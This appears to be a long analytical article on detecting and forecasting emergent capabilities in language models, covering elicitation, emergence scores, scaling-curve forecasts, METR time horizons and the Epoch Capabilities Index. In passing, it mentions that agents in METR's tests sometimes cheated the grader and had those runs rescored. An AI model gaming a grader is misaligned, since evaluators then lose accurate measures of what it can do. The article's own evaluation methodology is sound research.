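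One way to test Lu and colleagues' claim is to remove the examples from the prompt and see whether the jump disappears, but this also removes the demonstration of the answer format. Given only an instruction, a base model may continue with another instruction, as if the text were a list of exercises. A score of zero could then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it misinterpreted the prompt. A third condition, using examples with the right layout but from an unrelated task, would help distinguish these explanations. The models needed only the layout if those examples restore the jump, but needed examples of the task itself if only real examples restore it.

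The explanation also doesn't account for the shape of the curve. Berti and colleagues note that in-context learning need not improve abruptly with scale, whereas Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence was about abrupt gains. To explain a jump, researchers would have to show either that in-context learning itself improves steeply at that scale or that the scoring method makes its gradual improvement look steep.

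Examples alone also can't explain why two models given the same examples perform differently. All the GPT-3 models received the same kind of worked sums, and a few dozen sums contain very little information about how to carry digits. The larger models must have had more ability before they were prompted. Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence does not depend on the mechanism, so the ability to use examples can itself be emergent.

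Lu and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to test with and without examples, and to be cautious about attributing every jump in performance to a new skill. It is less convincing as evidence that nothing emerged. Whether a model needs examples to perform a task matters less for safety testing, because any user can put examples in a prompt.

### When fine-tuning reveals and when it teaches

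Fine-tuning often gets better performance from a model than any prompt can, but it may do so by adding the capability the evaluator was looking for. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls training elicitation if it makes behaviour the model could already reach more reliable, and creation if it makes new behaviour reachable. Evaluators can't tell which has happened from the training method alone, because imitation of examples and reinforcement learning can each do either.

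This definition needs a cut-off, because a language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability and so, in a strict sense, can reach almost anything. An evaluator could count a behaviour as reachable if the untrained model produces it at least once in 10,000 tries and more often than guessing would. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a more formal basis for distinguishing surfacing a latent capability from imparting a new one.

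Several practical checks point one way or the other:

| Check | Suggests the capability was there | Suggests training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample many answers before fine-tuning | Correct answers appear more often than by guessing | No correct answers in thousands of tries |
| Fine-tune on the same layout with unrelated content | The score rises almost as much | The score hardly moves |
| Vary the number of training examples | A few dozen are enough | The score keeps rising over many thousands |
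| Test on harder cases than those in training | The gain carries over | The gain stays with the trained cases |

None of these is decisive alone. A model can learn a simple new rule from a few dozen examples, and a latent skill may need a lot of training before it shows. The number of examples is most informative when the task requires facts. The answer key for 50 four-option questions contains at most 100 bits of information. If training on those answers lifts a model far above chance on thousands of questions about other facts, the model must have already known most of those facts and learned how to give its answers.

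It is harder to tell whether a model already had a skill when the skill is a procedure, such as solving equations, because every worked solution demonstrates the method and could teach it. The equal fine-tuning on maths problems therefore could not settle whether the small models already had the skill.

To measure what models can already do, an evaluator should therefore plot each model's score against the number of training examples, starting from zero. Suppose two small models both score zero with a plain prompt, but one reaches 50% after 50 training examples and the other only after 50,000. The prompt probably held back the first model, while the second still had most of the task to learn.

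## Locating a jump and forecasting it from smaller models

After fairly eliciting each model's capabilities, the evaluator can plot the scores against scale. The plot shows where a jump occurs and how abrupt it is, but not whether it was predictable. To test that, the evaluator needs to forecast the jump using only the smaller models. Researchers disagree about how often such forecasts succeed, partly because they have tried them on different parts of the curve.

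### The emergence score

The creators of BIG-bench proposed a single number for how abruptly a score rises, and Schaeffer and colleagues used it to search the benchmark for jumps. If the models are in order of scale and their scores are y₁, y₂ and so on, then

emergence score = s × (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign s is +1 if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest, and −1 if it is smaller. The denominator is the size of a typical step in score between neighbouring models. The result is large when one or two steps account for most of the change.

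Suppose six models, ordered by size, score 2, 2, 3, 4, 48 and 60%. The range is 58 points, and the steps between consecutive models are 0, 1, 1, 44 and 12 points. The median squared step is 1, so dividing the range by its square root gives an emergence score of 58. If the models instead score 2, 14, 25, 37, 48 and 60%, the range is the same, but every step is 11 or 12 points. The median squared step is then 144, its square root is 12, and the emergence score is about 5.

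The emergence score separates these two cases well, but it depends heavily on which models are in the ladder. A perfectly even rise over n models always scores n − 1, so a steady climb scores 5 with six models and 11 with twelve. Adding small models with nearly flat results raises the score much more. If the second ladder also had six smaller models alternating between 2% and 3%, most of its steps would be 1 point and its emergence score would be 58, even though the climb from 2% to 60% would be just as gradual.

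If more than half the steps are zero, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. This happens with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 and 60%, even though they show a very clear jump. The formula also measures shape and ignores size, so scores of 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 5.0% get an emergence score of 30 for a gain of 3 points. It doesn't account for the distance between models in compute.

An evaluator can easily fix some of these problems by keeping the denominator from falling below the standard error of a step, and by comparing emergence scores only between tasks that were run on the same models. Even then, the score is best used to pick out curves to inspect. Schaeffer and colleagues treated it that way, writing that it only suggests emergence.

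### Thresholds and the width of the rise

The emergence score does not show where on the ladder a capability emerges. To locate that point, an evaluator needs a threshold, preferably a fixed one. A single threshold does not show how suddenly the capability emerges, however. With a threshold of 50%, the two example ladders have the same emergence point, between the fifth and sixth models, although one jumps and the other climbs steadily.

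Two thresholds, such as 10% and 50%, show both. If each model uses twice the compute of the one before and straight lines connect neighbouring scores, the first ladder gets from 10% to 50% as compute doubles, while the second needs about 11 times as much compute for the same rise. A developer can compare this width, the increase in compute between the two thresholds, with the increase planned for the next model. Adding smaller models with flat scores doesn't change the width.

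As with the emergence point, the spacing of the models limits how precisely we can measure the width. If the score rises from 4% to 48% between two models that differ tenfold in compute, the true rise might take much less than a tenfold increase in compute.

### Curves that can describe a jump

One can fit a curve to all the models at once and extend it to larger ones. Four forms are commonly used for this. Q is accuracy, C is compute, and the other letters are fitted constants.

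| Curve | Formula | Constants |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in log accuracy | −ln Q = A / C^α | 2 |
| Sigmoid | Q = b + a / (1 + e^(−k × (log C − m))) | 4 |
| Floored sigmoid | The larger of a floor F and a sigmoid | 5 |
| Broken power law | Q = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f) | 6 |

The power law in log accuracy already produces an S-shaped accuracy curve. If a model scores 20% and one with ten times the compute scores 40%, the formula gives α ≈ 0.24 and forecasts 59% after another tenfold increase. For models smaller than the first, each successive tenfold reduction in compute gives 6%, 0.7% and 0.02%. On an ordinary plot, the series looks like a flat line followed by a rise, although one formula with two constants produces all of it. On a 200-question test, the two smallest models would probably get only one or two answers right between them, too few to fit the formula.

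The broken power law, which Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed, lets the exponent change as compute grows. Far below the compute d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. Far above d, the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁), and f sets how gradual the bend is. The extra constants let the curve fit a jump closely once it has happened. But if every model in the ladder lies well below d, their scores contain almost no information about d or c₁, so very many different curves fit the data equally well. The floored sigmoid has a similar problem when all the models score at the floor, which is why the hinted forecasts needed prompts with added help.

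### Testing the curves on larger models

The way to find out which curve is right is to hide the largest models and try to forecast them:

1. Choose the candidate curves, the score and the acceptable error before looking at the results.
2. Fit each curve to the smaller models only, and forecast the hidden ones.
3. Lower the cut-off and repeat, until only models at the floor are left in the fit.
4. Compare the errors with those of a crude guess, such as the score of the largest model in the fit.
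5. Refit with single models left out, to see how far the forecast moves.

For the example ladders, fitting the two-constant power law to the first four models gives very different results:

| | Fifth model, forecast | Fifth model, true | Sixth model, forecast | Sixth model, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder with a jump | 5% | 48% | 6% | 60% |
| Steady ladder | 55% | 48% | 68% | 60% |

The forecast is 7 or 8 points too high on the steady ladder, which might still be good enough for planning, but it completely misses the jump on the other ladder. This failure is evidence that this method could not predict the jump from these four models. A forecast based on more questions or a continuous score might still have predicted it.

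Lowering the cut-off matters because a curve that forecasts well once scores have started to rise can fail when it is fitted only to models whose scores are still at the floor. A designer interested in emergence should therefore report the lowest cut-off at which each forecast still worked.

How closely a curve fits the small models is a poor guide to how well it will forecast larger ones. In the Apple experiments, Krajewski and colleagues compared the broken power law with the two-constant power law on held-out runs of larger models. The broken power law fit the smaller models more closely, but its average forecast error over twelve benchmarks was 2.5 points, against 2.0 for the two-constant law. Each forecast better on six benchmarks. Choosing the better curve for each benchmark would reduce the average error to 1.5 points, but a forecaster can't do this without already knowing the larger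 models' results. An evaluator who uses the held-out models to help choose a curve needs still larger models to measure its error.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested models of several sizes in 2024. They checked whether performance y followed

y = a × e^(c × L) + b

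where L is the model's loss on a fixed body of text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or made what they call a breakthrough, a sudden improvement that is hard to extrapolate.

They also showed that seemingly harmless choices, such as which text to measure the loss on, can change how models compare. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, models trained on two different web collections (C4 and RedPajama) fell on the same curve when the loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, the same change of text reversed which training collection looked better.

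Scaling trends also depend on the rest of the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and the DataDecide project had both used, and found clearly different trends on three. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in Gadre's results but rose cleanly in DataDecide's. The two projects differed in the number of answer options, among other things. BoolQ showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in DataDecide's, because DataDecide's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

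The BoolQ case suggests that some irregular scaling comes from ladders that are too short. The 39% also applies to only one formula, which counts a task that follows a clean sigmoid as a breakthrough even though another curve might fit it well. So the figure isn't an upper limit on what can be forecast, but it is a good reason to distrust any method tested only on a few benchmarks where performance scales predictably.

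Krajewski and colleagues reached a much more hopeful conclusion a few months later. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted the two-constant power law to each benchmark separately. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1, and they estimated the guessing level by training ten tiny models. The curves fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the results of larger runs with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, the forecast was off by only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the true score.

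A second formula dropped the fixed ratio and took parameters (N) and training tokens (D) separately:

−ln Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

On runs held out for their size or their unusually high ratio of tokens to parameters, its average error was 1.8 points.

This is strong evidence that benchmark scores can follow simple laws within one training recipe, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can predict a jump. The fit excluded every run less than 5 points above chance, where scores were noisy, so each forecast started after the capability had begun to appear. The largest run forecast also used only 6.7 times the compute of the cut-off, while the flat part of an emergent curve can last for several factors of ten.

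Their own checks support this. They counted a fit as reliable if its error was below 10% of the true score, then moved the cut-off to see how much compute each benchmark needed. Forecasts were reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. On maths and code, the models in their C4 ladder never scored above chance, so the method had no trend to fit.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest because they cover different data. Lourie and colleagues counted every task in a broad collection, including those where small models show nothing useful. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and the part of each curve where progress is visible. A developer whose model already scores 10% on a test can expect a decent forecast for the next, somewhat larger model, but neither result gives much reason to trust a forecast from models that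 are still guessing.

### Direct and two-stage forecasts

A direct forecast predicts a large model's accuracy from its compute. A two-stage forecast first predicts the model's loss from its compute or size, then converts that loss into accuracy. The second method is attractive because the loss on a correct answer usually improves while accuracy is still flat, which gives the first stage a trend to extrapolate.

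Large companies have used both kinds of forecast. Krajewski and colleagues describe how OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate on HumanEval from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The average changed smoothly with scale, although performance on individual problems sometimes got worse. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this kind of forecast needs problems that even the small models solve occasionally. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta used a two-stage forecast, which used compute to predict the loss on the correct option of ARC Challenge questions and then converted that loss into accuracy with a sigmoid.

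Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, reduced the compute needed for the two-stage method. They wanted to forecast the performance of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They built a ladder of 16 smaller models by training four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of text each. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

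For the first stage they fitted

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte and E is a level below which it can't fall. For the second they fitted a sigmoid from L to accuracy, using about 1,400 checkpoints from all 16 runs. They smoothed the scores over neighbouring checkpoints, dropped the noisy first tenth of each run, and added an artificial point where a loss of zero gives perfect accuracy. Without that point, the fit sometimes broke down on tasks that the small models could hardly do.

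On four of eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 points. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. When they tried to predict accuracy in one step from N and D, the average error was more than 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues found the opposite on their own models, where the direct curve was clearly better:

| | Krajewski and colleagues | Bhagia and colleagues |
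|---|---|---|
| Average error, direct | 1.5 points | Over 30 points |
| Average error, two-stage | 4.4 to 4.7 points | About 4 points |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 throughout | 20 to 200 in the ladder, about 380 and 570 in the targets |
| Compute of largest target compared with largest fitted run | Up to about 7 times | About 200 times |

The 1.5 points in the table equals the direct curve's average over five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison with the two-stage method apparently excludes GSM8K and the programming tests, which were harder to forecast.

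The set-ups differ in too many ways to show which method is better in general. The direct curve did well when the extrapolation was short and the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much farther, to models trained on far more tokens per parameter than any in the ladder, and the extra information in the loss seems to have helped there.

The two-stage method is least reliable in the middle of a jump, where the second stage can magnify an error in the first. Suppose accuracy rises from 25% to 100% along a sigmoid as the loss falls, and in the steepest part it gains 2 points for every 0.01 drop in loss. A forecast loss that is 0.05 too high then makes the forecast accuracy 10 points too low. On the flat parts of the sigmoid, the same error would barely change the forecast accuracy.

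The errors of the two stages can also cancel by luck. On BoolQ, which Bhagia and colleagues left out of their main set because it was noisy, the forecast loss of the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 11.4%. The conversion to accuracy was off by 4.3% even when it started from the true loss, but the combined forecast was off by only 1.8%. Anyone publishing a two-stage forecast should therefore report the error of each stage as well as the total.

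Their noise check is worth copying. For each of ten tasks, they measured how much a 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss varied over its last ten checkpoints. This variation correlated at 0.82 with the forecast error for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the check takes almost no extra compute and gives some warning of which forecasts will be poor.

It is harder to decide in advance which loss to use. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, predicting from the loss on the correct answers gave an error of 16.9% of the true score, while predicting from the loss on ordinary web text gave an error of 1.4%. On HellaSwag, the loss on the correct answers predicted the score better. Bhagia and colleagues suspect that the web text happens to resemble some of the tasks. This is plausible, but it is hard to know beforehand which tasks the text will resemble.

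They scored written-out answer options because none of the ladder models was large enough to answer with letters, and this choice also avoided a jump. With lettered options, all 16 models would probably have scored at chance, leaving the second stage with nothing to fit. Written-out options are sensible for tracking knowledge, but using them meant that the ladder, though it took little compute, did not test whether emergence can be forecast.

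### Proxies, learned forecasters and attainable scores

Work from 2026 tries to extract more information from existing models. Patel and colleagues forecast accuracy using their statistics on how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, to relate accuracy separately to such a statistic, to loss on web text, and to compute. They then tested each relation on the final checkpoint, after about 18 times as much training.

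Across ten benchmarks, the typical forecast error was 2.4 points using the expert solutions, 5.9 using the loss and 5.5 using compute. The expert solutions gave the best forecast on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag, that forecast was off by 0.3 points and the other two by about 10, but on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it was off by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exactly right.

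Patel and colleagues fitted each of their 80 statistics to the first half of the early checkpoints and kept the one that best predicted the second half. This is fair because it never uses the final result. The main limitation is that all the checkpoints come from a single run. They write that it is an open question whether the same regularity holds from small models to large ones, which is the question that matters most for a model ladder.

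Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small network to extend learning curves instead of using a formula. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 DataDecide runs on 66 tasks. The network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to each of 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the rest of the curve.

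The network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a sigmoid from loss to accuracy, even though only the sigmoid was given the true later losses. The network also did better on Pythia models and on a hybrid architecture, where sigmoids and broken power laws had about four times their usual error. About nine tenths of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that takes past accuracies as input, and the rest came from using the separate token probabilities.

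The network also gives a range for each forecast, and ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. When Hu and colleagues used the network to predict which of two training runs would end with the higher score, it was right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the sigmoid.

These errors look more impressive than they are, because many of the scores barely change. On MMLU, always predicting the average accuracy of the training curves misses by only 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the sigmoid and 2.0 for the network. A forecaster that learns from past curves also depends on what those curves contain. The small DataDecide models stay at the floor on many harder tasks, so the network's training curves probably include few large jumps. Hu and colleagues tested the network only on classification tasks, not on tasks with free-form answers such as worked maths problems.

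Zhang and colleagues made a different kind of forecast by fitting a sigmoid to the upper edge of the scores of further-trained models. The fitting penalty for a model above the curve is 49 times the penalty for a model the same distance below it, so only about 2% of the models lie above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 83% for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% for the hardest problems in MATH.

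In their test on later models, the share below the edge was off by 2.2 percentage points on average. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, so taking compute into account helped, but not enormously. The test included only amounts of compute that the earlier and later models both covered, so it is a forecast across time and does not show that the edge can be extended to larger models.

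In a search for emergence, the edge is most useful as a baseline. If many new models score above it at the same compute, as happened on the MATH problems, something other than pretraining scale has improved, and a jump in the newest models is weak evidence of an effect of size. Updating the edge also takes fairly little testing. By choosing which models to test, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same curve with about a fifth of the evaluation budget.

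## Detecting new capabilities in frontier models

For most frontier systems, outsiders have no small models to test, so they cannot use them to forecast what the larger system will do. Companies sell these systems through an interface and rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Successive releases also differ in more than scale, so an evaluator can show that a new model does something its predecessors could not, but cannot show that scale is the cause.

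What the evaluator can ask is whether the new model does better than earlier progress would have led people to expect. This requires a different horizontal axis, and each of the usual ones has a drawback:

| Axis | What it shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Whether a model is ahead of the trend | Compute, data, training methods and running budgets all change with time |
| Combined index of many benchmarks | Whether a model is unusually good at one thing for its general level | Depends on which benchmarks went into the index |
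| Task difficulty | How hard a task can be before the model fails | What is hard for people may be easy for models |

Evaluators often give each model a single number, based on difficulty or an index, and plot it against release date. Release dates are easy to find, but they partly reflect business decisions. If a developer holds a model back for three months, it will look three months less advanced relative to the trend.

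### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

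1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, generally with the same instructions as the AI agent. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours count as 2 hours.
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated the grader, and rescore them.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
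4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, to take invented values, that h is 2 hours and β is 0.6. The model then succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks, and its 80% time horizon is only 24 minutes.

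A time horizon of 2 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and success on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

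A new skill might turn ten tasks from certain failures into certain successes but raise the time horizon only slightly, because the curve averages over the whole suite. Finding such a skill requires comparing the models task by task.

### Uneven difficulty and changing tasks

The S-curve rests on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

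An uneven axis can produce a false jump, as exact-match scoring can. A model series that improves at a constant rate will cross the flat region quickly, and its time horizon will seem to jump from a few minutes to half an hour. Evaluators can check for this by plotting each model's success rate against human time, as Fithian recommends.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the suite from 170 to 228. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, progress looked faster:

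| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had also switched to different software for running the agents, but this explains little of the change. On the old tasks, two of the five models tested under both systems, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, each of the three models METR ran under both systems had nearly the same time horizon with either one. METR thinks the added tasks probably just have a somewhat different mix of difficulty.

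Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the trend less than they affect the individual time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR's more skilled contractors took the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the trend.

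A claim about how fast models are progressing is safer than a claim about the exact time horizon of one model, but a claim about a new capability usually concerns one model.

### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Saturation hides a jump in capability just as a floor effect does, because a model slightly better than its predecessor and one far better both score near the top.

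*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people an estimated 8 hours or more, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. It consistently failed so few tasks that there was little evidence of where its success rate would drop below half, which is why the upper end of the interval is much farther from the estimate than the lower end. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in the whole suite, and the other times are guesses.

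Such an interval can establish little about a jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours), and Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, the trend predicts about 8 hours for Opus 4.6. Its estimate of 12 hours is then about two and a half months ahead of the trend, but the interval runs from two and a half months behind the trend to 13 months ahead. The result is therefore consistent with both no progress since Opus 4.5 and the largest leap on record.

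Comparing the two models on the same tasks is more informative than comparing their separate intervals. Much of each interval's width comes from uncertainty about whether METR's tasks are representative, which affects both models alike. But this comparison only helps while the older model fails some tasks that the newer one might also fail.

METR added a warning in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that adding longer tasks can solve this problem indefinitely. A project that takes months can usually be divided among several people, which is hard to do with a one-hour debugging task. If most very long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any length, and human working time would no longer measure difficulty. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed using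 the calendar time that a large team would need instead.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published an extended suite in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

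A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. It therefore supports a continuing fast trend, but is not evidence of a further acceleration. The estimate also came from a different set of tasks, and the January revision had shown how much changing the tasks can move the trend.

In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. Two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Both forecasts extrapolated from a smooth trend but differed by a factor of four, so whether a result is surprising depends heavily on the forecast it is compared with.

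Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

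The evaluation-writing task is now where three-digit addition was for the smaller GPT-3 models. Every model scores at the floor, so a future jump would be easy to see, but the score can't be used to predict it. Reviewers could also rate each proposed evaluation on several qualities, such as whether the task is feasible and whether the grading works. This would provide a second score that could rise before any model writes a useful evaluation.

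### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with saturation differently, by linking old benchmarks to new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In its basic form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

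1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability (its index value), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The steeper this rise, the sooner the benchmark saturates after models begin to succeed on it, and the narrower the range of capability over which it can separate models. A statistical fit estimates C_m, D_b, and α_b together from every available score.

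Two models that share no test can be compared through a third model that has taken both tests. Suppose that α is 0.1 for both an easy benchmark and a hard one. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on the hard one, and a third model scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. By the formula, a model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is 20 points above it. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one, and the new model is 20 points ahead of the old one.

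Training on the test task also distorts this scale. Suppose the third model's developer had trained it on tasks like those in the easy benchmark, and it would have scored 73% without that training. The true difference would then be only 10 points. One inflated score has less effect when there are 41 benchmarks and many models, but if most new models had inflated scores, the frontier would appear to advance faster than it really does.

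Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that index values are meaningful only as differences between models. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But this follows from the assumed shape of the curves, so a bend in the index over time is weaker evidence than a bend in a measure with natural units, such as the number of working programs.

The index is good for detecting changes in the overall pace of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for an acceleration by looking for a date when the slope changes. Epoch AI acknowledges that this assumes a single breakpoint, although a real acceleration might be gradual. METR used index trends in November 2026 when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast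 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Faster progress on an index doesn't necessarily mean that a new capability has emerged. The index's slope can double while every individual skill improves smoothly, and a new skcan appear while an average over 41 benchmarks hardly moves. Indices for single subjects are more sensitive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

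Researchers can also plot scores on a new task against the index, much as they do with capability axes built from open models. A model far above the fitted curve is better at that task than its general level implies. This is often a better sign of a new capability than a high score, because it excludes the improvement that general progress would explain. A model can also do worse than its index implies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees, including the two with the highest index values.

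### Was Claude Mythos ahead of the trend?

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The review distinguishes the skill of finding flaws in software from the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack.

One analysis of exploitation combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

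Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this result, because the interval excludes zero and one of the benchmarks behind the gain, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws to attack. All-or-nothing scoring is also an unlikely cause. ExploitGym gives credit only for a complete attack, but Mythos Preview also made a big jump on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for each of 16 steps towards full control of the target.

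The result also held under different assumptions about the highest achievable score. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% of its flaws permit the attack that the benchmark requires, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. It found similar results with any maximum of at least 50%.

The review also explains why some sceptics had seen no lead for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks were close to saturated. The gap appeared only when evaluators tested the April version on newer, harder benchmarks. An evaluator who reports that two models are equal should therefore show that the test could have detected a difference.

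Differences in testing are harder to rule out. The benchmarks allow 1, 8, 12 or 16 attempts, which does not matter much if every model on a given benchmark gets the same number. But many scores came from the developers' own reports, and a developer may be better at getting results from its own model than from others. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are less affected by this problem because it tests models from several companies itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

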